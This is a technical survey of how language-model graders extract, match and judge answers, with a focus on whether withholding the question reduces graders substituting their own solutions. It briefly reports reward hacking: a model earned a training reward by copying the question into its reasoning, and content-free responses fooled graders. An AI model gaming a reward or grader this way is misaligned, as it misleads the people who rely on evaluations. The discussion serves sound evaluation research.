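Giving the grader the text of the options solves the problem of missing letters. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (Yan, Sawada and Goyal, 2025) splits a multiple-choice question between two prompts. The model under test receives the question without the options and writes a free-form answer. A second model, the *projector*, receives that answer and the options but not the question, and picks the option that fits best.

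The projector's prompt instructs it not to solve the question again. It must convert numbers to the same units and compare them, match ideas and equations, and always choose an option, even if none fits well. If several fit equally well, it must choose the first in alphabetical order.

In one example, the design worked as intended. The question was which of four things is not part of an atom, and the correct answer was "isotope". Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, answered correctly when it could see the options. Without them, it wrote that a molecule, ion, nucleus, quark or photon is not part of an atom. Phi-4 then served as its own projector and chose "nucleus", which was wrong but matched what it had written.

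Yan and colleagues tested six models as projectors on explanations from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. The experts who created the questions also wrote the explanations. The projectors picked the correct option for 95.5% to 99.3% of 448 explanations. When the same models judged whether each explanation was correct, they accepted 25% to 83% of them, or 66% to 97% if they also had the correct answer.

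That is a large difference, but the test contains only correct explanations. A projector that ignored the explanation and answered correctly by itself would get full marks, and so would a judge that accepted everything. Testing whether a projector corrects mistakes would require explanations that lead to options known to be wrong.

The rule that the projector must always choose an option is also questionable. In one case, a model derived a formula that matched none of the options, and the projector chose one "despite the slight discrepancy" in a coefficient. If the projector guesses among four options, a response that matches none of them still earns a point about a quarter of the time. Letting the projector reply N, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this.

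These problems complicate the study's main finding that models differ less under this method than under standard testing. On the 198 hardest GPQA questions, the gap between the best and worst of six models was 37.4 points with standard testing and 12.1 points with GPT-4o as the projector. Yan and colleagues conclude that standard tests exaggerate the differences between models, but a projector that guesses or contributes its own knowledge would also bring the scores closer together. Formatting also narrowed the gap. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.7% to 35.3%, but 29% of its responses in the standard test had no readable answer. The best model, Phi-4, fell from 58.1% to 47.5%, at least partly because questions are harder without options.

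The researchers also tried a projector without a language model, which picks the option that shares the most wording with the response. The tested models usually scored lower with it than with Phi-4 as the projector, by up to 17 points, and the researchers take this as a reason to use a language model. Word overlap is surely a crude way to match answers, but the higher scores with Phi-4 don't prove that it matched responses to options more accurately, because a projector that substituted correct answers for the tested model's own would also raise the score.

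Their design for word problems, which replaces the numbers with variables, protects better against substitution. In one original problem, Brett is 14 and in four years his sister will be three times as old as he is now. The model under test sees only names such as *age1*, *years* and *mult*, and has to find the formula for the sister's current age, mult × age1 − years. The projector turns the model's reasoning into a line of code without seeing the problem or the numbers, and a program fills in the values to get 38. A projector might still repair a faulty formula, but it can't report a number it worked out itself. The drawback is that someone has to write a template for each problem, and the researchers used only 100.

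### Extracting from the response alone

The simplest design gives the extractor only the response. Caldarella and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the extractor and prompted it for "just the answer itself, no explanations".

Caldarella and colleagues especially needed a faithful extractor because they wanted to know how often models reach the right answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. They cut each reasoning trace after every step, made the model under test answer immediately, and extracted that answer. A text-only Qwen3 model got 55.8% of GPQA questions right with its full reasoning, but would have got 77.9% if it had stopped at the first point where its answer was correct.

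Rare extraction errors could badly distort the second figure, because one correct answer anywhere in the trace counts as a success. The Qwen3 traces averaged about 125 steps. If an extractor could solve a question and replaced the model's answer with its own at 1% of the stopping points, independently, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁵, or about 72%. Substitutions probably wouldn't be independent, but an extractor that is accurate enough for ordinary grading may still not be accurate enough here.

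The researchers repeated part of the analysis with a newer extractor, Qwen3.5-4B, and the results barely changed. As with the sufficiency test, the two models are closely related, so they could make the same errors. The prompt also doesn't specify what the extractor should output when a response contains no answer, a situation in which other extractors have made up answers.

### When the response gives the question away

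A response can reveal the question even when the grader's prompt leaves it out. Yan and colleagues told the models under test not to quote, paraphrase or repeat the question, but Phi-4's response about the atom still began by saying that it had "to determine which component is not part of an atom". The projector therefore had the question as well as all four options. It still based its choice on the response, so in this case the instruction not to solve the question may have mattered more than leaving the question out.

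For the sufficiency test, a trace that repeats the question is a more serious problem. If t′ already contains q, the two prompts hold the same information, and the predictions will usually agree however poor the reasoning is. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem when they used the score as a training reward, since a model could earn the reward just by copying the question.

They therefore created a stricter version, written SR with a minus sign, which also deletes any paraphrase of the question before the verifier reads the trace. Models trained with the ordinary score as a reward improved on the stricter one too, so they had not merely learned to repeat the question. This conclusion depends on how well the deletion works, and the researchers don't explain how they find the paraphrases.

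Deleting too much can also make a good trace look bad. The trace about the string of ones and zeros begins by writing out the string. That repeats the question, but it is also the first step of the solution, and the rest makes no sense without it. A strict filter would remove this step and a lenient one would keep it, so the trace's score could depend on the filter. This matters less in answer extraction, because the extractor needs only the final answer.

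Even a few numbers can reveal what a question is about. The shirt solution mentions 25%, 10%, $40 and a shirt, so a reader can easily guess that the question is about discounts. But the solution leaves out the word "further", so the reader still can't tell that $26 is wrong. A shorter excerpt reveals less, so an extractor could start with the last few lines and read the rest only if those lines contain no answer.

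### A two-stage pipeline

These parts can form a pipeline for tests with an answer key. The pipeline is a proposal, and its error rate is unknown.

In the first stage, an extractor reads the response without the question or the key. It copies the final answer word for word and reports whether it found one answer, several or none. If a multiple-choice response doesn't give a letter, the extractor also receives the options. A program then checks that the copied text occurs in the response. This check would catch an extractor that reported $27 for the shirt solution, which never mentions 27.

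The second stage compares the extracted answer with the key. A program can do this for numbers and letters. For other answers, a language model receives only the extracted answer and the key, and replies that they match, that they don't, or that it depends on the question, as it would for "George Washington" and "Washington".

The pipeline gives the grader the question only if the match depends on the question or the response contains several possible answers. It should not give the grader the question when the extractor finds no answer, because the grader would then have nothing to report except its own solution. When there are several answers, the grader also receives a list of them, copied from the response, with a short label for each. It must pick one from the list or reply that the response is unclear.

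Here is how the pipeline would handle the shirt solution and three variations on it, with $27 as the key:

| How the response ends | What the extractor finds | Question needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So the shirt costs $26." | $26 | No | Wrong |
| It breaks off after "35% of $40 is $14." | No final answer | No | No answer |
| "First sale: $30. Second sale: $26." | $30 and $26 | Yes, and the grader picks $26 | Wrong |
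| "It costs $27, or $26 if you add the discounts." | $27 and $26 | Yes | Unclear, unless a rule decides |

In the last case, a grader that can solve the problem may still pick $27 because it is correct, even though the response didn't commit to it. A rule set in advance, such as marking any response with two rival answers as wrong, would take this decision away from the grader.

The first stage can also fail if the response reveals enough of the question. One way to check is to run the extractor again on a sample of responses, with the question included. The sufficiency test makes the same comparison, but with the stated answer removed from the text. If a response clearly states one answer and the two runs differ, at least one run has misreported it, and a person can quickly see which.

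Evaluators should also report the share of each system's responses that were graded with the question in view. If the share is 3%, those grades can change the system's score by at most 3 points. The share will probably be higher for systems with untidy output, which was enough to reverse a ranking in the earlier toy model. If two systems are 2 points apart and 20% of one system's responses were graded this way, someone should check those responses by hand before declaring a winner.

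## What withholding the question gains and loses

Few studies have run the same grader with and without the question. None tested answer extraction, the task that needs the question least, so the evidence comes from graders that judged whether an answer was correct. Withholding the question greatly improved one of these graders and made little difference to others. It made grading much worse when the question contained requirements that the answer had to meet.

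### Fewer false alarms without the question

The largest improvement from withholding the question was reported in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), which studied what a grader needs to see. Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down 37 predictions, including that removing the question from a grader that also lacked the source would lower its balanced accuracy by at least 0.10. Instead, balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790.

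The test used HaluEval QA, a dataset that pairs a correct answer with a plausible false one for each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged both answers to 500 questions without an answer key. It judged each answer three times, and the majority verdict counted. In the first two rows of the table, the share of false answers flagged is derived from the other two figures.

| What the grader saw | Correct answers flagged | False answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
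|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 54% | 83% | 0.645 |
| Answer only | 20% | 78% | 0.790 |
| Question, answer and source passage | 15% | 85% | 0.852 |

Without the question, the grader caught slightly fewer false answers. The whole improvement came from flagging far fewer correct ones.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the grader to produce its own answer and use it as the answer key. This would cause many grading errors if the grader's own answers were often wrong, and they may well have been. In another experiment in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 45% of questions from this dataset correctly without a source passage. If a grader with that accuracy rejected every answer that differed from its own, it would flag 55% of the correct ones, close to the 54% that Gemini flagged. But Gemini and Haiku are different models, so the match could be a coincidence.

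The two prompts also differed in wording, so the missing question may not account for the whole improvement. The dataset is another possible cause, since 0.790 is surprisingly high for a grader that sees only the answer. HaluEval's false answers come from a language model, while its correct answers come from an older dataset and are often just a name or a date. Without the question, a grader has no reason to object to a bare name, so it could do well by passing short answers and flagging full sentences. That approach would not work on most other data.

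Withholding the question would also have looked worse if the wrong answers had included true statements that don't answer the question. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the response is "Sydney is the largest city in Australia", a grader without the question sees only a true statement.

### Where the question made little difference

The same researchers found that adding the question had little effect on another dataset, RAGTruth, which contains answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. People had marked the errors in these answers, and the graders had to quote the faulty text. Adding the question changed the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, by between −0.015 and +0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a larger set of answers, the grader found 62% of the errors with the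 question and 64% without it, and raised 15.0 false alarms per error-free answer instead of 14.0.

Adding the source passages helped much more, raising the three graders' F1 scores from between 0.19 and 0.22 to between 0.34 and 0.48. In another experiment, on 166 answers, adding the source raised the share of errors found by 32 percentage points, but adding the question did not help find errors or reduce false alarms.

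One answer shows why the question is of so little use here. A user had asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the model replied that the passages didn't give it, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A grader that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, and knowing the question would hardly have helped. The grader flagged the answer once it could read the passages.

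Showing the question didn't cause extra false alarms on RAGTruth, as it did on HaluEval. One reason may be that, without the passages, the graders already flagged between 73% and 80% of the text in error-free answers, which left little room for more. RAGTruth's answers are also longer than HaluEval's, so they probably reveal more of the question.

Withholding the question can also help a grader that has an answer key. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that two Qwen2.5 graders wrongly passed far fewer responses with no real content when the prompt left out the question, especially in mathematics. The larger grader improved much less on open-ended reasoning questions, where graders often need the question to compare answers. The comparison counts only wrongful passes, so it can't show whether the graders also rejected more correct answers.

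### A small difference that could be noise

Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Finance Bench*, found that a model grader agreed with human labels slightly more often when it saw the question. They had models answer 330 questions about companies' sustainability reports, and people labeled each answer correct, incomplete or incorrect. Llama 3.1 8B then assigned the same labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. It chose the same label as the human on 165 answers (50.0%) without the question and on 179 (54.2%) with it. If "correct" and "incomplete" count as the same label, the figures are 272 and 280.

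Is a gap of 14 answers more than sampling noise? A rough test treats the two runs as independent samples. The average match rate is 344/660 = 0.521, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.521 × 0.479 × 2/330) ≈ 0.039.

The difference is 0.042, or about 1.1 standard errors. A gap at least this large would appear about 28% of the time if showing the question had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favor of withholding the question to 12 points in favor of showing it.

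However, the samples aren't independent, because the grader labeled the same 330 answers both times. A better test looks only at the answers where the question made the difference between matching the human label and not matching it. Let b be the number of answers that matched only with the question and c the number that matched only without it. The totals tell us that b − c = 14, and McNemar's test for paired data gives

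z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 14/√(b + c).

The result depends on b + c, the number of answers that changed, which can't be worked out from the totals. If 20 changed, 17 for the better and 3 for the worse, z is 3.1 and the question clearly helped. If 100 changed, 57 for the better and 43 for the worse, z is only 1.4. The gap passes the usual threshold of 1.96 if about 50 or fewer of the 330 answers changed. Checking this would require both labels for every answer.

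Even a significant result would be weak evidence about better graders, because this one was very weak. A program that called every answer correct would have matched the human annotators 174 times. Llama matched them less often than that without the question and only slightly more often with it. It did better at separating incorrect answers from the rest, a task on which the same program would have matched the annotators 237 times.

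Mankour and colleagues chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their main experiments because it matched 227 of the human labels. They tested it only with the question in its prompt, so we can't tell whether including the question helped.

### When the question sets the requirements

Suppose a prompt requires a product description of under 100 words, all in lowercase. A grader without the prompt can't detect that a 150-word description is too long, and may even mark the missing capitals as an error.

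Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 78% of the violations when given the instruction, but 38% when given only the response and a list of the kinds of requirement that might apply.

They then tested what happens when a model revises its response using the grader's feedback. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. The grader reported apparent problems with each response, the model that wrote the response revised it, and a program checked the revision. In one condition, the grader saw only the response. They call this grader "blind", but elsewhere they use the word for graders that see the question but not the source.

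In the same kind of loop on 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B wrote and revised the solutions, and the grader saw each worked solution with or without the problem.

| Feedback before the revision | IFEval requirements met | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (original responses) | 84% | 88% |
| From a grader without the instruction or problem | 70% | 85% |
| From a grader with the instruction or problem | 88% | 86% |
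| Only told to revise | 87% | 69% |
| Accurate report from the checking program | 90% | 91% |

On IFEval, feedback from the grader that hadn't seen the instruction did more harm than no feedback. Revisions based on this feedback fixed 90 violations but broke 331 requirements that the original responses had met. Models that were only told to revise fixed 98 violations and broke 56 requirements. The grader had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 broken requirements as violations. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else.

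When the researchers repeated the process on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell with each round, from 85% to 73% after one, 71% after two and 68% after three.

Showing the grader part of the instruction helped only if that part contained requirements. When the grader saw the user's request without any of its requirements about format, length, wording and structure, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, so knowing the topic didn't prevent most of the harm. In another test, showing the grader a random selection of the requirements, 63% of them on average, raised the share met by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 4.8 points with the full set.

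The arithmetic results are less clear. Feedback from the grader without the problem lowered the share of correct solutions by 3.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 7.7 points to no change. Feedback from the grader with the problem lowered it by 2.0 points, which could also be noise. One reason may be that a worked solution usually repeats most of the numbers in the problem, so the grader loses less information. Another is that Gemini was a poor checker in either case, with only 20% of its reports right when it saw the problem and 14% when it didn't.

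With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, feedback raised the share of correct solutions by 5.7 points when the grader saw the problem and lowered it by 3.7 points when it didn't. Two repeat runs gave smaller differences in the same direction. So the Gemini result doesn't show that graders in general can do without the problem in arithmetic.

Requirements can also come from a grading guide. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. When the researchers withheld the grading rules but kept the question, agreement among the models fell from 0.77 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect, though agreement doesn't measure whether the grades were right. The average score GPT-5.4 Pro gave also rose by 0.87 points, as one would expect if it could no longer tell what to deduct points for.

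A response can also contain a false claim that it meets a requirement. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives this as a limitation of labeling responses without their prompts. A response may state that the model is following its higher-priority instructions when the model has handled a conflict between instructions wrongly, and a grader can't tell this from the response alone.

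### Answers that are unclear on their own

Even when the prompt sets no special requirements, some answers make sense only next to the question. Here are some invented examples:

| Response | Answer key | What the grader is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "2,500 metres" | 2.5 | The question asked for kilometres |
| "He died on the way back" | Captain Scott died | Who "he" is |
| "The second option" | Isotope | The list of options, in order |
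| "There isn't enough information" | C | Whether option C says this |
| "Each child gets 3 apples" | 3 | The question asked how many apples were left over |

In most of these cases, a careful grader can notice that something is missing and ask for it. It may not need the whole question. The unit is enough in the first case, and the list of options is enough in the third and fourth. The pronoun is riskier because the key mentions Captain Scott, and a grader may assume that "he" means Scott.

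The apple problem is the most difficult case because nothing seems to be missing. If four children share 15 apples equally, each gets 3 and 3 are left over. The response answers the wrong question but happens to give the right number, so a grader that compares "3" with "3" will pass it.

Researchers who label large numbers of responses have had to write rules for some of these cases. *CompOrca* (2026), which labels whether the responses in a training dataset comply with their requests, counts "not enough information" as compliance only if the request lists it as an option. Otherwise, it counts as a failure to answer, so a grader must see the request to apply this rule.

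Sometimes even seeing the question isn't enough for a grader to decide whether an answer matches the key. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a method for improving graders that have an answer key, treats a match as also depending on the scoring criterion. If the question doesn't say how precise an answer must be, the evaluator has to give the grader a rule.

### Seeing the question doesn't guarantee that a grader uses it

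In one set of tests, graders often missed answers to the wrong question, even though they had the question and could in principle have caught them all. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a competition in which graders received a text, a question and an answer, and scored the answer from 0 to 100. The organizers mixed up the questions and answers, for example by pairing an answer with a different question about the same text. In other cases, they scrambled the question's words or replaced it with random text.

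Such answers should mostly score close to 0. The table gives the average scores in two of these tests. The paper's text and captions contradict each other about which test changed the questions and which changed the answers, so the table labels them only by number.

| Grader | Original pairs | Mismatched pairs, test 1 | Mismatched pairs, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83 | 59 | 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 58 | 59 |
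| GPT-4.1-nano | 66 | 26 | 49 |

Mistral barely distinguished between matched and mismatched pairs. GPT-4.1-nano did best in both tests, but in one it still gave mismatched answers an average score of 49.

Some of the high scores were deserved. In one case, the text was about a Czech party's election committee and the question was about producing insulin with bacteria. One model replied that the text didn't contain the answer, and Gemma rightly gave it 100. But Gemma also gave 95 to a model that explained how insulin is made, although the answer was supposed to come only from the text. Šindelář and Bojar doubt that deserved scores can explain why the averages fell so little. They suggest that the graders confuse a correct answer with one that is only on the right topic.

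Withholding the question from graders like these may lose less than it seems, because they don't reliably use the question when they have it. The tests didn't measure how much less, since every grader saw a question. The graders were also small models that mostly answered without much reasoning, and today's best models would probably catch more of the mismatches.

### When to withhold it

The effect of withholding the question depends on the grader's ability as well as the grading task. A grader that can't answer a question reliably may reject correct answers when it sees the question, as probably happened on HaluEval. Withholding the question is still a poor remedy when the grader has no answer key, and on HaluEval, adding the source passage worked better.

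The table applies this to the five grading jobs. For two of them, extraction and testing whether the reasoning leads to its answer, no study has compared error rates with and without the question. The advice on those two is therefore based on how the jobs work and on reports of graders supplying their own answers.

| Job | What withholding can prevent | What it can lose | Withhold the question? |
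|---|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | The grader reports its own answer | The meaning of "the second option", or which of several results is the answer | Yes, unless the response is unclear without it |
| Matching with a key | The grader solves the problem instead of comparing answers | Units, required precision, and whether the response answers the right question | Usually for numbers and letters, less often for open-ended answers |
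| Judging correctness without a key | The grader uses its own wrong answer as a key | Whether the answer is relevant and meets the requirements | No. Add a source or a key if possible |
| Checking the reasoning | The grader solves the problem and excuses flawed steps because the answer is right | Misread conditions and broken instructions | No, except for a separate check of the calculations |
| Testing whether the reasoning leads to its answer | The grader fills gaps or corrects mistakes using the question | Facts that the reasoning uses but doesn't repeat | Yes, but supply the missing facts if the reasoning may rely on them |

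## Ways to limit the bias while keeping the question

A grader that judges correctness or checks reasoning needs the question, so it can solve the problem itself and grade against its own answer. A developer can make this less likely by telling the grader not to solve the problem, giving it a solution, showing it the candidate's work one step at a time, or leaving as much of the grading as possible to fixed rules.

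### Telling the grader not to solve the problem

Adding a line to the grader's prompt takes almost no effort. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) receives the question, the correct answer and the candidate's answer, with instructions to ignore any explanation and a reminder that "we are just trying to grade the answer". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) splits grading between two prompts. The first extracts the final answer from the response and includes the warning "Do NOT invent content". The second compares this answer with the key and accepts a short answer only if it means the same thing "without requiring extra assumptions".

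The bluntest wording comes from *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which studies how models recite familiar solutions to elementary school problems. The researchers tell a GPT-4o grader that the problem and the answer are correct and free of typos, then order it, in capitals, not to question the answer. They call this line very important because without it the grader questioned the problem instead of the student's answer, but they give no figures.

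Telling the grader to use only the key helps, but it leaves most of the bias in place. In the swapped-key experiments, which provide the best measurement, this instruction removed about a third of GPT-4o's loss from random swaps. Training may work better, judging by the small Llama model that learned to follow students' mistakes, but nobody has tested that model as a grader.

Telling a grader never to question the key also makes it enforce bad keys. One of the physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. The key assumes a maximum of 10⁷ cycles, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. A grader that follows the key will fail a candidate who used 10⁶.

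"Do not solve the problem" is probably the wrong instruction for a grader that checks reasoning. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses almost the opposite instruction. Its grader has to go through a solution paragraph by paragraph, using "verification, recalculation, or reflection", and stop at the first error. A grader can't do this without doing some mathematics itself. It might help to tell the grader to recalculate each step from the steps before it, and not to compare the result with its own final answer, but this is a guess.

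### Giving the grader the solution

*JudgeBench* (2024) compared how well models solve problems with how well they pick the correct one of two responses to the same problems. Each model's two accuracies were close. GPT-4o picked the correct response only 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Recognizing a correct solution was apparently not much easier than producing one, so it makes sense to give the grader the correct answer.

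In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) tested this idea broadly. They use the term *privileged information* for anything that makes grading easier and is available to the grader but not the candidate. It can be a worked solution, guidelines for rating responses to a particular prompt, earlier human ratings, or a written description of an image. A grader given a correct solution can compare the candidate's response with it instead of solving the problem itself.

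Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the response people preferred in 88.1% of RewardBench's 2,985 response pairs without privileged information and in 94.4% with it. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as Pro without the information. The information here was general guidelines, not solutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of them from samples of 20 rated responses, which seem to have come from the benchmark, so the guidelines may be partly tailored to it.

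The second test used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each grader's preferences followed the average of five human raters. With all the extra information, the correlation more than doubled, and both Gemini models did better than a single human rater, whose correlation was 0.55. That comparison favors the models because, according to the paper, a model wrote the guidelines from people's ratings of the same prompts. The reference answers don't have this problem, and they helped most, raising the correlation by more than 0.20.

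The extra information didn't clearly reduce graders' preference for their own responses. This preference played a part in 43.3% of errors without the information and 45.5% with it. Those percentages match 13 out of 30 errors and 5 out of 11, so the samples may be too small to show an effect.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the answer itself. Two relatively cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Each model then graded all the answers at three levels of reasoning effort. For 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the grading material and measured reliability, which is 1 if the graders are interchangeable and 0 if the score depends only on who graded.

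| What the grader had besides the question and the response | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and marking criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The detailed criteria made no measurable difference once the graders had the official answer. Without the criteria or the official answer, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and graders that reasoned more came closer to the scores they had given with the full material. They could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out. On questions that only the official answer could settle, the score gaps between answers shrank to about a third of their former size.

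When graders had the full grading material, the expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores as the cheap ones. They differed from the cheap models' consensus by 3% to 4% of full marks, no more than the cheap models differed among themselves. No human marked these answers, so the result doesn't show whether any of the models would match an examiner.

The Thai bar exam study had a similar result on harder material. Agreement among Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when the researchers withheld the official answer, a bigger drop than when they withheld the grading rules. The test covered only 15 essays, and even the 0.77 figure has a wide 95% interval, from 0.54 to 0.91.

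Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Three of the same 15 essays reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decides the case, and the grading rules don't cover this situation. One examiner gave these essays 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, 22 of 26 model graders scored them in or near the generous range and none consistently took the strict view, so if the strict examiner is right, most of the models made the same mistake.

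Having the official answer doesn't stop a grader from excusing bad reasoning either. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three essays 7.5 or 8 points. It wrote that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but put the essays in the category for good reasoning because their conclusions were correct.

Asking graders for separate marks might limit the bias. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, the grader has the verified answer and a worked solution. It gives separate marks for four things: whether the final answer is correct, whether there is any explanation, whether the reasoning is along the same lines as the worked solution, and whether the answer follows from that reasoning. Two graders, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on the correctness of nearly all of 2,634 answers. This agreement doesn't show whether separate marks make graders stricter about reasoning,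 because correctness is the easiest of the four to judge when the answer is in the prompt.

### When the extra information is wrong or incomplete

A grader that relies on a solution will also repeat the solution's mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The models had no solution, the official one, or a deliberately false one. Official solutions reduced the graders' errors. Some of this improvement probably comes from how errors were measured, because the models were compared with human markers who had also worked from the reference answers.

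False solutions made the marks less accurate, which the researchers take as evidence that models defer to whatever reference they receive. GPT-4o seemed to do the opposite with swapped keys, rejecting answers that matched a false key. Perhaps a complete but false solution is more convincing than an absurd name. The graders still ranked the answers in much the same order, so a false solution may affect comparisons between students less than it affects their marks.

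Incomplete references cause a different error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked 624 answers that had been graded against lists of reference answers. The grading wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the lists left out acceptable answers. For 26 answers that were marked wrong against the references but that human annotators judged factually correct, graders with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while graders with retrieved facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

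Extra material may not help models rank essays. In the physics study, marking guidance didn't bring the models' ranking of 55 essay scripts closer to the human ranking. Example essays with marks moved the models' average mark close to the human average, but the correlation between the two rankings stayed near zero.

### Checking one step at a time

Long arguments are hard to grade even when the grader has the solution. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 48 flawed proofs for six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their "blind" condition hid the reference solution and the marking scheme but still showed the grader the problem, so they did not test withholding the question.

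Without the solution and the scheme, the best model's agreement with the experts was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. With them, no model reached 0.70 under ordinary prompting, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.76. The average improvement was only 0.06, and some small models, such as GPT-5-mini, did worse because they couldn't follow the reference proof. The small improvement is surprising because people had made the flawed proofs by inserting errors into the reference proofs, so a grader could in principle have found many of the errors by comparing the two.

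Ospanov and colleagues had the model write an argument for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judge those arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement to 0.63, from 0.45 with a majority vote of 16 attempts. But the method needs a reference solution, and the grader still reads the whole proof at once.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested step-by-step grading on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which the grader has to find the first faulty step. The grader either read the whole solution at once or judged each step in a separate call, with the problem and the earlier steps in view. Solutions average 7.6 steps, so judging each step separately takes more computation. The researchers therefore also tried a majority vote over eight readings of the whole solution. The scores combine how many errors the grader located with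 how many of its reports were right, and a perfect score is 100.

| Grader | One reading | Eight readings, majority vote | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

Checking step by step worked best for all four models, but much of the improvement came from the extra computation. Step-by-step checking beat eight readings by 0.8 to 3.9 points. The models are also older open-weight ones, and the strongest improved less than the weakest when compared with a single reading.

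This design also keeps the grader from excusing a flawed step because the final answer is right. When it judges the third step, for example, it hasn't seen any later steps, so it doesn't know the candidate's answer yet. In effect, the design withholds that answer instead of the question. The grader can still solve the problem, but it can't compare its solution with the candidate's answer until the end. The overall scores don't show how much this mattered. A better test would use flawed solutions with right answers, like the ones that many graders gave full marks.

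Separate checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a grader wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent. A sound solution with eight steps then passes only 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time. This may be why the larger DeepSeek model's score on the easiest problems fell from 83.9 to 80.3.

Recent graders still miss many faulty steps when they read a whole solution. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested them on 200 solutions to competition problems, with every step labeled by people. When Claude Opus 4.6 called a step faulty, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the faulty steps. On a score that rewards both catching errors and passing sound steps, GPT-5.4 reached 83.9 and Opus 4.6 reached 73.7.

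Wang and colleagues improved on most single graders by having several copies of gpt-oss-120b grade separately and then discuss their findings. The graders see the problem, but the model that leads their discussion sees neither the problem nor the solution, because the researchers worried that it would form its own opinion and steer the graders toward it. The study doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the problem and solution from the discussion leader.

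### Using fixed rules

A fixed matching rule can't work out its own answer to the question and substitute it for the key, but it also can't recognize a right answer in unexpected words. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured the effect of this weakness on replies to short factual questions, which a model could answer or decline. One grader was a program that looked for accepted answers and for phrases that signal a refusal. The other was Qwen3-30B, which saw the question and the answer key. People and a Claude model had labeled the replies without knowing which model wrote them or how either grader had scored them.

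On 240 random replies, the rules matched the final labels 83.8% of the time (39 errors) and Qwen3 matched them 97.1% of the time (7 errors). On 60 other replies, chosen because the two graders disagreed, the rules were right 10.0% of the time and Qwen3 86.7%. Grading with the rules instead of Qwen3 also changed the results of two of the study's main hypothesis tests.

Some of the rules' errors came from not detecting that a model had declined to answer, which is not a problem in most grading. The random sample also included only replies to prompts that set no strict format. The rules would probably do much better if candidates had to give only an answer, so the loss on some benchmarks would probably be smaller than 13 points.

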